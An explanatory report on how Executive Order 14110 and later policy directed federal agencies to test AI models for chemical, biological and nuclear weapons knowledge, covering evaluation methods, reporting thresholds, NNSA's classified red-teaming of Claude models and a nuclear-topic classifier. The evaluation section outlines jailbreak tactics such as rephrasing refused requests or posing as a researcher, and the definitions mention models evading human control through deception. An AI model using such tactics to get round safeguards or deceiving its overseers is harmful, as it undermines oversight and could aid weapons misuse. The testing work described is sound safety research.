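# Executive Order 14110 and the federal testing of AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk

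## Why would a government test AI models for weapons knowledge, and which agencies could do it?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. Most of it dealt with privacy, civil rights, jobs, competition and the government's own use of AI. A few provisions directed federal agencies to examine whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how to test for this. The Department of Energy had to build tests, the Department of Homeland Security had to report to the President, and the Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity.

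President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. A follow-on national security memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024, stayed in force until June 2026. Federal testing of AI models continued after both documents lost force, but in a different form and partly under other names.

### The worry of 2023

The models at issue are general-purpose. A company trains one on a very large body of text, and it can then write code, draft letters and answer questions about chemistry. The worry was that, even if its developers never set out to teach it about weapons, a model would learn enough science to give expert advice to someone with bad intentions and no training.

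Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a Senate subcommittee three months before the order. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts to test whether AI models could help someone use biology to cause harm. He said that some of the steps involved require a great deal of specialist expertise and knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. The models of the time could supply this knowledge for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers put guardrails in place, such as trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving harmful output.

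Amodei based that forecast on a trend in computing. By his figures, the number of chips that developers used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling yearly. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of very roughly six to twenty times a year. The trend is a reasonable argument that models would get much better at something, but a weaker argument about weapons in particular, because nobody had published a measurement of how skill at the difficult steps rises with computing power. Amodei also deliberately kept the findings in his testimony general, with no success rates and no comparison against a person with a search engine, so outsiders could check little. The laboratory evidence concerned biology, and he only suspected that similar misuse might be possible for chemical and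 nuclear weapons.

Still, Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that both Democrats and Republicans at the hearing expressed concern. Amodei said the government officials Anthropic briefed privately found the results disquieting.

The order's legal definitions reflect the same fear. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, created the category of "dual-use foundation model" for large, broadly capable models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The first example in the definition is a model that makes it much easier for people without expertise to devise, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons. A model falls into the category even if its developer ships it with safeguards,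 evidently because a user may find a way around them and reach the capabilities underneath.

### Finding out what a model knows

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or will output, in this case about CBRN weapons. The two often differ. A model may contain dangerous information but not provide it when asked, or it may answer the question but get the chemistry wrong. Testers have several methods, which measure different things.

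The cheapest kind of test is a question set. Experts write a fixed list of questions with an answer key, a program puts them to the model, and the score is the share it gets right. Anyone with the set can run it again on next month's model to compare scores. But a quiz score is weak evidence of whether the model could guide a novice through a long practical task, and it loses most of its meaning if the questions leak into the training data of later models. Testers would also hesitate to publish a very good set of weapons questions, because the questions themselves could be sensitive.

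In red-teaming, people or programs play the adversary. The order defines it as an organized search for weak points in an AI system, which testers often conduct in a closed setting with the developer's help. A red-teamer might rephrase a refused request, split it into innocent-looking parts or pretend to be a vaccine researcher, and keep trying until an attempt works. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the next attacker may be cleverer or have more time.

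Neither method directly measures whether the model helps a person, which was the concern. Testers need an uplift study for that. Uplift is how much better someone can do a task with the model than without it. Testers usually borrow the design of medical trials. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both groups the internet but only one the model, and have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

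Suppose 8 of 40 people succeed using only the internet, and 14 of another 40 succeed using both the internet and the model. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, a measured uplift of 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 4 to plus 34 points, so the result is consistent with both a useless model and a very worrying one. Larger groups cost more and take up more of the experts' time. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make an actual weapon, the task has to be a harmless substitute or a written plan, which leaves some doubt about how well the result applies to real weapons.

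All of these methods depend on someone who can judge the answers. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a layperson cannot tell a working laboratory procedure from nonsense. A competent chemist or biologist can often catch the errors, but it is harder to judge whether a correct answer is dangerous. The answer may add little to what is in any undergraduate textbook, or it may get the reader past the step where untrained people usually fail. Few people understand how weapons programs work and where they go wrong well enough to tell the difference. Amodei called this kind of red-teaming "difficult, but essential" and thought it natural for government and other third parties to lead in domains where they have specialized expertise.

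A company can hire biologists to grade a model's answers about biology, as Anthropic did. It largely can't do the same for nuclear weapons, because the law controls the knowledge needed to grade those answers.

### Secrets, and who may hold them

Restricted Data is the Atomic Energy Act's term for the information it protects about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and about the production and use of the nuclear materials in them. This information counts as secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it, so in principle the category could include a correct weapon design that a chatbot produced.

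Other information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that its release would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how bad the damage would be. These rules come from an executive order rather than the Atomic Energy Act.

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard or restrict access to. Export-controlled technical data is a common example.

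The classification categories matter to testing because they can apply to the questions, the answer key and the results. An engineer at an AI company who lacks a security clearance may therefore be unable to learn which questions the company's model answered correctly.

### The agencies

The Department of Energy was the obvious candidate for the nuclear work. It maintains the American nuclear arsenal through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department that also works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons abroad. Its laboratories employ the country's weapon designers and have supercomputers. The department's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), posted the day after the order was signed, lists its 17 national laboratories, AI work going back to the early 1960s, and experience with both open science and classified projects. It also describes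 El Capitan, a machine due at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2024, chiefly for NNSA's work on maintaining the nuclear stockpile. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a system called CITADEL already let researchers process export-controlled and other protected data on the laboratory's supercomputers.

The department was a reasonable candidate to test models for biological weapons knowledge. It had pooled its laboratories' expertise in 2020 to work on COVID-19, and it kept a biopreparedness program going afterwards. But universities, health agencies and the military also know a lot about pathogens.

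Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which the department formed in 2017 from older offices for nuclear detection and health, helped cities and federal agencies detect and prepare for CBRN attacks. CWMD did not design weapons or run a weapons laboratory, but it had staff whose job was to consider what attackers might try. That background was more useful for writing a threat report than for building a technical test.

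The third body is part of the Department of Commerce and has changed its name twice. Commerce contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Amodei had proposed as overseer of AI testing because it is a measurement agency. Two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce announced a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's purpose as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

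On 3 June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The office's duties changed less than his rhetoric suggested. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list omits nuclear and radiological weapons. An office that leads unclassified tests is in any case poorly placed to judge nuclear weapon designs, and CAISI was told to coordinate with the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security.

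The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The preferred term is now "Super Intelligence", or SI, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the change applies to executive agencies' correspondence, websites and other non-statutory documents. The center's new name presumably follows from that order, and Reuters used it on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new term does not widen the subject because, as Giella notes, the 2026 order defines SI by pointing to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which Biden's order also used. The duties listed on the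 center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to the departments that answer to the President. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for Congress, explains that an order's legal force comes from either the President's constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated. Orders generally govern what officials do and affect private people and companies only indirectly. Biden's order invoked a statute, the Defense Production Act, to have AI developers report to the government on their most powerful models.

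An executive order cannot draw money from the Treasury beyond what Congress has enacted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). The closing provisions of Order 14110 made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Department of Energy therefore had to pay for its new tests out of funds it already had, or wait for Congress to vote more. The closing provisions also ruled out any right that a person could enforce in court, so no outsider could sue over a missed deadline.

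An executive order also cannot bind the next President. It stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a rule about notices to workers on union membership. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Presidential memoranda, such as the one Biden issued on AI in 2024, can be revoked the same way.

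Congress can make such a policy last by writing it into statute. In June 2026, more than two years after the institute began, the House science committee advanced a bill to do this for the Commerce center (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Revoking an executive order withdraws its instructions but leaves intact any finished reports, working software and powers that departments hold under statute. An agency with the authority and money to continue the work may do so unless someone tells it to stop.

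## What exactly did the order tell each agency to do, and by when?

The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in Order 14110. The five that bear most directly on AI models and weapons are all in section 4. Their deadlines run from the order's signing on 30 October 2023.

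| Agency | Task | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Make developers of very large models report on them, including red-team results (4.2(a)) | 28 January 2024 (90 days) | The federal government, through Commerce | No; a statute protects confidential answers |
| Defense | Contract for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity (4.4(a)(ii)) | 27 February 2024 (120 days) for the contract; none for the study | The Secretary of Defense and four other officials | No |
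| Homeland Security | Evaluate how people could misuse AI for CBRN threats, and recommend oversight (4.4(a)(i)) | 27 April 2024 (180 days) | The President | No |
| Energy | Develop and, as law and money permit, implement a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds (4.1(b)) | 26 July 2024 (270 days) | None named | No |
| Commerce, through NIST | Write guidelines, including for red-teaming, and launch work on benchmarks (4.1(a)) | 26 July 2024 (270 days) | None named; meant for developers | Not stated, but guidelines for industry are of little use unpublished |

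### Energy's tests

In the Federal Register text, Section 4.1(b) of the order is less strict about dates than the table suggests. It gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop "a plan for developing" evaluation tools and testbeds, and to implement that plan as far as the law and available funds allowed. Later sentences require the tools themselves and guardrails to reduce the risks, but set no date for either. Energy could therefore argue that it met the deadline by writing a plan and starting the work. On a stricter reading, the plan is not implemented until the tools exist. The provision names no recipient for the plan, so no official had the job of deciding between the two readings.

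The tools had to test whether a model can generate outputs that "may represent" threats or hazards of six kinds: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. Advice on getting nuclear technology past export controls, for example, would be a nonproliferation threat. The list leaves out radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, although other parts of the order use the full term CBRN. This probably matters little, because Energy could add to the list. The words "may represent" are also easy to satisfy. Energy could use a question set or a red-teaming exercise, and did not have to run an uplift study to find out whether the output would help anyone.

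The order required tools and testbeds capable of assessing "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", meaning they had to work on models of the near future as well as current ones. It does not define "near-term" in years. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the best current model gets 90 right. Its successor can gain at most ten points, so a slightly better model and a vastly better one may get nearly the same score. If the current model gets only 30 right, there is more room for their scores to differ. Test writers therefore need tasks that every existing model fails. These are hard to write because nobody can check in advance whether such a task separates a dangerous model from a harmless one.

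The order tells the Department of Energy twice in the same paragraph to use "existing solutions," once with the qualifier "where possible." It doesn't define the phrase, which most naturally means adapting software, question sets and computers that laboratories, universities and companies already had. This made sense for a nine-month job with no dedicated funding. It suited the nuclear part least, because a good test built on secret knowledge was unlikely to be publicly available.

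Energy also had to do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". Testing of this kind produces hazardous material, such as prompts that get weapons advice out of a model and grades showing which advice was correct. Energy's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they could plausibly have other uses for this material. The phrase rules out such uses, though the provision appoints nobody to check that Energy complies. The phrase also puts on record that the biological and chemical work is defensive, which is useful for a country that has joined treaties banning both kinds of weapon.

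The most consequential gap is that section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy no power over developers. The Secretary had to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and third-party evaluators "as appropriate", but a company could decline to take part. A finding in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, describes the Secretary as tasked with leading development in testbeds, national security protections and the assessment of AI applications. That reading is generous, because the provision did not require any company to supply a model for assessment.

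The 2023 order did not require developers to join a federal evaluation program or meet safety criteria before deploying a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed both requirements in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would require the Department of Energy to set up an evaluation program for advanced AI. Developers above a set threshold of computing power would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not deploy a model to consumers in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the program's safety criteria.

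### The two studies

Section 4.4(a) covers all CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Homeland Security had to evaluate how AI could help someone develop or produce these threats and how it could help counter them. It had to consult the Department of Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The order also told it to draw, as appropriate, on experts from AI companies, universities and third-party evaluators.

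The report to the President had to describe progress, assess which types of AI model may present CBRN risks, and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. The scope was broad, and "publication" would include a developer posting a model online for anyone to download. But the President did not have to follow the recommendations, and the order required only one report, with no updates as models improved.

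Homeland Security also had to judge what models could do before the government had its new tools for testing them, because its report was due 90 days before Energy's plan for tests. It would have to rely on expert opinion, published research and whatever the companies chose to share.

The Defense Department's deadline was the earlier of the two and the easier to meet. By 27 February 2024 the Secretary had to "enter into a contract" for a study with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government on science. The order set no deadline for the study, so the department could comply in full before the study was written.

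The contract had to cover how AI can increase biosecurity risks, including through generative models trained on biological data, and how AI applied to biology can reduce them. The Academies also had to consider what could follow if developers trained models on the large collections of data that federal agencies hold and pay for on pathogens and on the molecules in living cells. A last clause let the Secretary of Defense add questions about AI and synthetic biology (the redesign of organisms at the genetic level), but none of these terms required the Academies to test a model.

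The study's recipients included the chair of the Chief Data Officer Council, a body of federal data officials, because one of its topics was government data. Section 4.7 required the council to write guidelines by 26 July 2024 for reviewing whether releasing federal data could aid CBRN weapons development. Agencies then had 180 days to review their own data. The Congressional Research Service puts that deadline at 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order. Section 4.4 also covered the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

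### Commerce's guidance and the company reports

Commerce had two jobs. Under section 4.1(a), NIST had to write guidelines to help developers red-team their own models, especially the most capable ones. It also had to work with Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available, and to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks" for evaluating harmful capabilities. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. The order gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what they should cover, but doesn't mention nuclear or chemical weapons there. Launching an initiative was a modest duty, and developers did not have to follow the guidelines.

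Section 4.2(a) told Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. Under the order's definition, such a model must have dangerous capabilities, learn from broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also generally learn by self-supervision, in which it predicts parts of its own training material without human labels. The dangerous capabilities the order lists are helping with CBRN weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

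A condition based on capabilities is hard to administer because nobody knows whether a model meets it until it has been tested. The order therefore used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

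The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, and set the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and 10^23 in under 17 minutes.

The order does not explain this thousandfold gap. Presumably the drafters thought that a specialized biological model could become dangerous at a much smaller size. If so, the rule and the definition are poorly matched, since a small model that handles only genetic sequences might exceed 10^23 operations but lack the tens of billions of parameters, or the wide range of uses, that the definition requires.

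The general threshold was high for its time. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2024 that most models in use fell below it, and cited an estimate that put OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. Five months later, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handled the reports, estimated in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. At first, companies may have had to report plans more than finished models.

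Companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, which was not due until six months after the reporting began. In the meantime, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers. The only weapons on the list were biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

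Commerce could compel answers because the order invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The prison term is the more serious penalty, since the fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model. Section 4.2(a) of the order covered only information, reports and records, though the statutory right to inspect "property" arguably extends to a model.

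The Act is about keeping American industry able to supply the national defense, and BIS had to justify its questions on those terms. In the Federal Register, it argued mainly that makers of military equipment would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know that the models were available, reliable and secure. BIS raised the fear that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use models to develop weapons only towards the end. That is an indirect legal basis for asking about bioterrorism, and it's hard to know whether a court would have accepted it.

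### One model, followed through the provisions

Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion parameters and means to train it on 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The model is therefore just above the threshold. Training takes about 35 days on a cluster of the size described above, running at a more realistic 40% of its theoretical speed. Suppose also that the proposed rule applied as BIS wrote it, and that the company trains the model in June.

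By 15 April the company must notify BIS of any such training planned up to 15 October. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them. It can describe its plans and its security, but it has no test results because the model doesn't exist yet. Training ends in early July. The company tests the model in July and August and can release it in early September, because neither the order nor the rule would have made it wait for Commerce to see the results. The next regular notice is due on 15 October and the answers to BIS's questions a month or so later, so Commerce may first see the red-team results in November, two months after the release.

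Suppose the company's testers found that the model gave untrained users real help in planning a biological attack. They also asked it some nuclear questions, but nobody on the staff could grade the answers. Commerce would receive the biological results, since the order names them. It is less certain that Commerce would receive the nuclear answers. They are not on the order's stopgap list, but BIS included a broader heading in its proposed questions, covering any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The notice attributes this heading to section 4.2(a) of the order, where it does not appear.

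The Department of Energy had people who could grade the nuclear answers, but it had no right to see them. It could ask the company, which could refuse, or the Department of Commerce. The order has companies report to "the Federal Government", which suggests that its drafters expected some sharing, but it sets out no procedure for it. The U.S. Code forbids officials to publish or disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. The provision does not settle whether giving the information to another department counts as disclosure.

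Without anyone's cooperation, the Department of Energy could still pay to use the released model, as any customer can, but its testers would run into the company's filters and refusals. If the company had posted the weights online, the department could download them and remove the safeguards itself, as anyone else could.

The other two departments would not have been entitled to anything from this model. Homeland Security could consult the company while preparing its report, but that report was due in April 2024 and the order did not require another. The National Academies would be working under a contract with the Defense Department, and that contract gave them no right to a private company's model.

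If the model in the example had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer would not have to report it, even if better training data made it more capable than a rival just above the threshold. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year, as Amodei estimated, a developer could match the example model a year later with 6 × 10^25 operations and would not have to report that model either, unless Commerce had lowered the threshold in the meantime. A model trained on DNA sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations would exceed the biological threshold, but the proposed rule left such models to a separate survey.

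### Publication, and what "transparent" means

Section 4.1(b) and both parts of section 4.4(a) do not call for publication, although other parts of the order explicitly do. The Treasury had to issue a "public report" on AI and cybersecurity in banking, and the President's science advisers had to "make publicly available" a report on AI in research. Energy itself had to issue a public report on AI and the electricity grid by 27 April 2024, the same day that Homeland Security's report on CBRN threats was due to the President. The omission from sections 4.1(b) and 4.4(a) looks deliberate, although the order gives no reason for it. The order did not forbid publication either, so each agency could decide how much to release.

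This may conflict with Section 3 of the order, which defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". If transparent means open to outsiders, a testbed built around secret nuclear questions cannot meet the definition, because outsiders are not allowed to see the questions or the scores. The word could also mean only that the testers document their methods and that a second laboratory with the right clearances could repeat the test and get the same result. The Department of Energy could meet that narrower standard in secret, but then only people with access to the tests could catch a mistake.

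The drafters may not have had secret work in mind. The definition of "testbed" also covers tests of privacy technology, and the order uses the same word for facilities where outside partners would build AI models for science and energy. In any case, the definition applies only to testbeds, and section 4.1(b) also calls for "AI model evaluation tools," which the order doesn't define. A classified question set that runs on an ordinary server is arguably a tool, so Energy could keep it secret without contradicting the definition.

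## What did the Department of Energy build?

The Department of Energy's plan for tools and testbeds was due on 26 July 2024. That day the administration announced that federal agencies had reported completing all the order's 270-day tasks on schedule. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), Energy had "developed and expanded" AI testbeds and model evaluation tools. The department was using the testbeds to look for risks that AI models might pose, especially to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security.

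The announcement claims more than the order strictly required by that date, since a plan and a start on the work would arguably have been enough. It is also vague, naming no tool, laboratory or model. It omits the guardrails that section 4.1(b) called for and mentions neither biology nor chemistry, although "national security" could cover both. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) summarized Energy's milestone as expanded testbeds for AI hardware and software, including privacy technologies, which gave little indication that the task concerned weapons.

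### What Energy means by a testbed

At the Department of Energy, a testbed is usually a computer. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes (linked computers). Researchers use them to find out, for example, whether a new chip runs AI models faster or on less electricity. The testbeds include machines from Cerebras, which makes the world's largest processors, and experimental chips that imitate brain neurons.

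The department also uses the word for software platforms on which people attack an AI model and measure how well it withstands the attacks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has two of these, both for the energy industry. An evaluation of weapons knowledge, by contrast, consists mainly of questions, people who know how to ask them and people who can grade the answers, and the computer only runs the model.

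The choice of computer does matter when the questions are classified. Typing a classified question into a company's public chatbot sends it to the company's servers, so the model has to run on a machine that the government has cleared for such material. The machine also needs enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model like the one in the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Energy has testbeds and other computers for open science, controlled unclassified information and classified data, and few other institutions can offer all three.

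The department says laboratory teams use the testbeds to red-team AI models. It also makes the testbeds available to several other agencies and collaborates on tests for risks to public safety, the economy, society and cybersecurity, and risks involving weapons of mass destruction. Its account includes no laboratory, model or result for the weapons tests. The account is undated but uses the name "U.S. AI Safety Institute", which the Commerce Department dropped in June 2025, so it probably describes the situation before then.

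Much of the equipment seems to be older than the order. The Department of Energy says it has developed and deployed testbeds "over the past decades", and describes them as rigorous, transparent and replicable, the same three adjectives the order uses in its definition of a testbed. The day after Biden signed the order, the department wrote of its "AI testbeds" as something it already had and would now use. It had worked with Cerebras since the company's first system of this type. The El Capitan supercomputer arrived after the order, but the department had planned it before Biden signed.

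The Department of Energy has not published a dated list of its testbeds, so it is impossible to tell how many are new. The order called for reusing old machines when it told the department to draw on "existing solutions". Reuse also meant that this part of the work did not depend on the order. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published nine months after the order was revoked, still lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven facilities.

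### Nuclear weapons

NNSA started testing AI models before the deadline. In April 2024 it began to test Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In May, Hruby and Adams (2024), two senior NNSA officials, told a Senate committee that the agency was "red teaming artificial intelligence models for proliferation risks".

The tests became public in November. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed its model was the first frontier model to run in one. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. The tests may therefore have run on Amazon's equipment rather than on any of the seven laboratories' testbeds, but Axios does not say.

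The pilot continued until February 2025 with a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. NNSA was still testing the model months after the public had begun to use it, so the findings could help Anthropic with later safeguards but could not have delayed the release.

The 2025 strategy describes a red-teaming capability for understanding how a model could help a non-state actor, or a country seeking nuclear weapons, to develop or advance a "nascent nuclear weapon capability". A terrorist group might need help with basic physics, and would struggle to get nuclear material even with a chatbot's advice. A government with its own engineers knows the basics, and might gain more from advice on one difficult technical problem. A test that covers the first case well could easily miss the second.

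NNSA and Anthropic have described the method only in outline. They have not published how many questions the tests included or how experts graded the answers, and Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings. It is also unclear whether anyone compared the model's help with what a person could find online. Without that comparison, the tests could show that a model gives out sensitive information but not how much uplift it provides.

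Even so, the nuclear part of the assignment is the best documented, with a starting date, a named company, two named models and confirmation from officials. In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) said that Energy had already used its testbeds and tools "to test models' risk to nuclear security". It did not say that Energy had tested models for biological or chemical weapons risk.

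The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), part of the Trump administration's budget request to Congress for NNSA, lists among its priorities keeping experts who can evaluate frontier models' nuclear and radiological knowledge "at appropriate classification levels". Covering radiological knowledge fills one gap in the order, whose list of threats left out radiological weapons. NNSA also told a House committee in 2025 that it was using red-teaming to reduce the risk of adversaries or non-state actors exploiting AI.

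The following year's request, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, repeats the line about experts and identifies the program that leads NNSA's work on how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. That program, Nuclear Threat Science, mainly works to understand and defeat improvised or stolen nuclear devices. It is developing a framework for assessing how improvements in AI add to an adversary's nuclear capabilities. It plans to cover both proprietary and open-source models, and does not need a developer's cooperation for the latter.

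Some of the new money would go towards studying what happens when someone combines AI tools with open-source codes, presumably programs that simulate nuclear processes. This is a sensible extension, because a model that can run and modify a simulation may be more useful to a weapons program than one that only answers questions, and testing models only with a set of questions would not reveal the difference.

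The request would raise the program's funding by 35%, from $148.0 million to $200.1 million. The increase is a poor measure of spending on AI, because the program also pays for experiments on explosives and nuclear materials, assessments of foreign weapons and reviews of new reactor designs. The request does not list the cost of testing models separately.

The most concrete published product of NNSA's work is a classifier, announced with Anthropic in August 2025, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It is the closest thing on the public record to the guardrails that the order had called for, though it appeared after the revocation. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides built it when NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could lawfully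 show the company, Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and they tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, roughly three quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 tries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. A rate that high would be a serious nuisance in real traffic, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about events in the Middle East, and a second step that reviews flagged conversations together cleared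 them. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

All of this rested on a voluntary arrangement that either side could end. In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump had directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. It is unclear what became of NNSA's work with the company.

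### How ready the nuclear tools were

NNSA later bid for money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays federal agencies to replace outdated technology, and described its own equipment as inadequate in the bid. The bid succeeded, and the investment began in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement that Energy had completed its task.

The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28,372,000 project with three workstreams. One will use machine learning to track the edges of wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites. Another will move a tool for assessing radiological accidents from desktop software to the cloud. Neither involves testing AI models for weapons knowledge. The third is for AI infrastructure, on the grounds that NNSA's limited facilities prevent "rapid evaluation of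 models for nuclear security threats".

An agency that wants money for modernization has a reason to criticize what it already has. The complaint is also compatible with the July 2024 announcement, because tools can exist and still be slow. But it fits what is known of the Claude tests, which ran from April 2024 to February 2025 and, as far as Anthropic has disclosed, covered two models. Anthropic released the second about two months after NNSA started testing the first. At that pace, NNSA could not have kept up with one developer, let alone the whole industry.

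The fund does not show how much of its money is for AI. That workstream also goes beyond testing other people's models, since NNSA wants to build and deploy its own for nuclear security. Energy's 2025 strategy calls in-house nonproliferation models critical for assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' models. It does not explain why, but a model with specialized nuclear training could perhaps help grade answers when human experts are scarce.

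According to the fund's latest published figures, it had transferred 37% of the money, and NNSA had committed about $7.8 million. The project was on schedule, but most of the improvement was still to come.

### Biological weapons

The clearest biological project was at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, an NNSA laboratory that designs nuclear weapons but also has a bioscience division. On 10 July 2024, about two weeks before Energy's deadline, the laboratory announced a study with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the study would support the executive order, and OpenAI (2024) said the order gave the national laboratories a role in evaluating the biological capabilities of frontier models.

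The study is explicitly linked to the order, but Los Alamos paid for it through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which funds the laboratory's own research ideas, not through a new federal testing program. OpenAI supplied access to its models.

OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 gave people a "mild uplift" on written tasks about creating biological threats. But someone can describe every step of a laboratory procedure and still ruin the sample, so the new study would have people do the work in a real laboratory, with harmless materials. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described the first experiment as getting *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to produce insulin.
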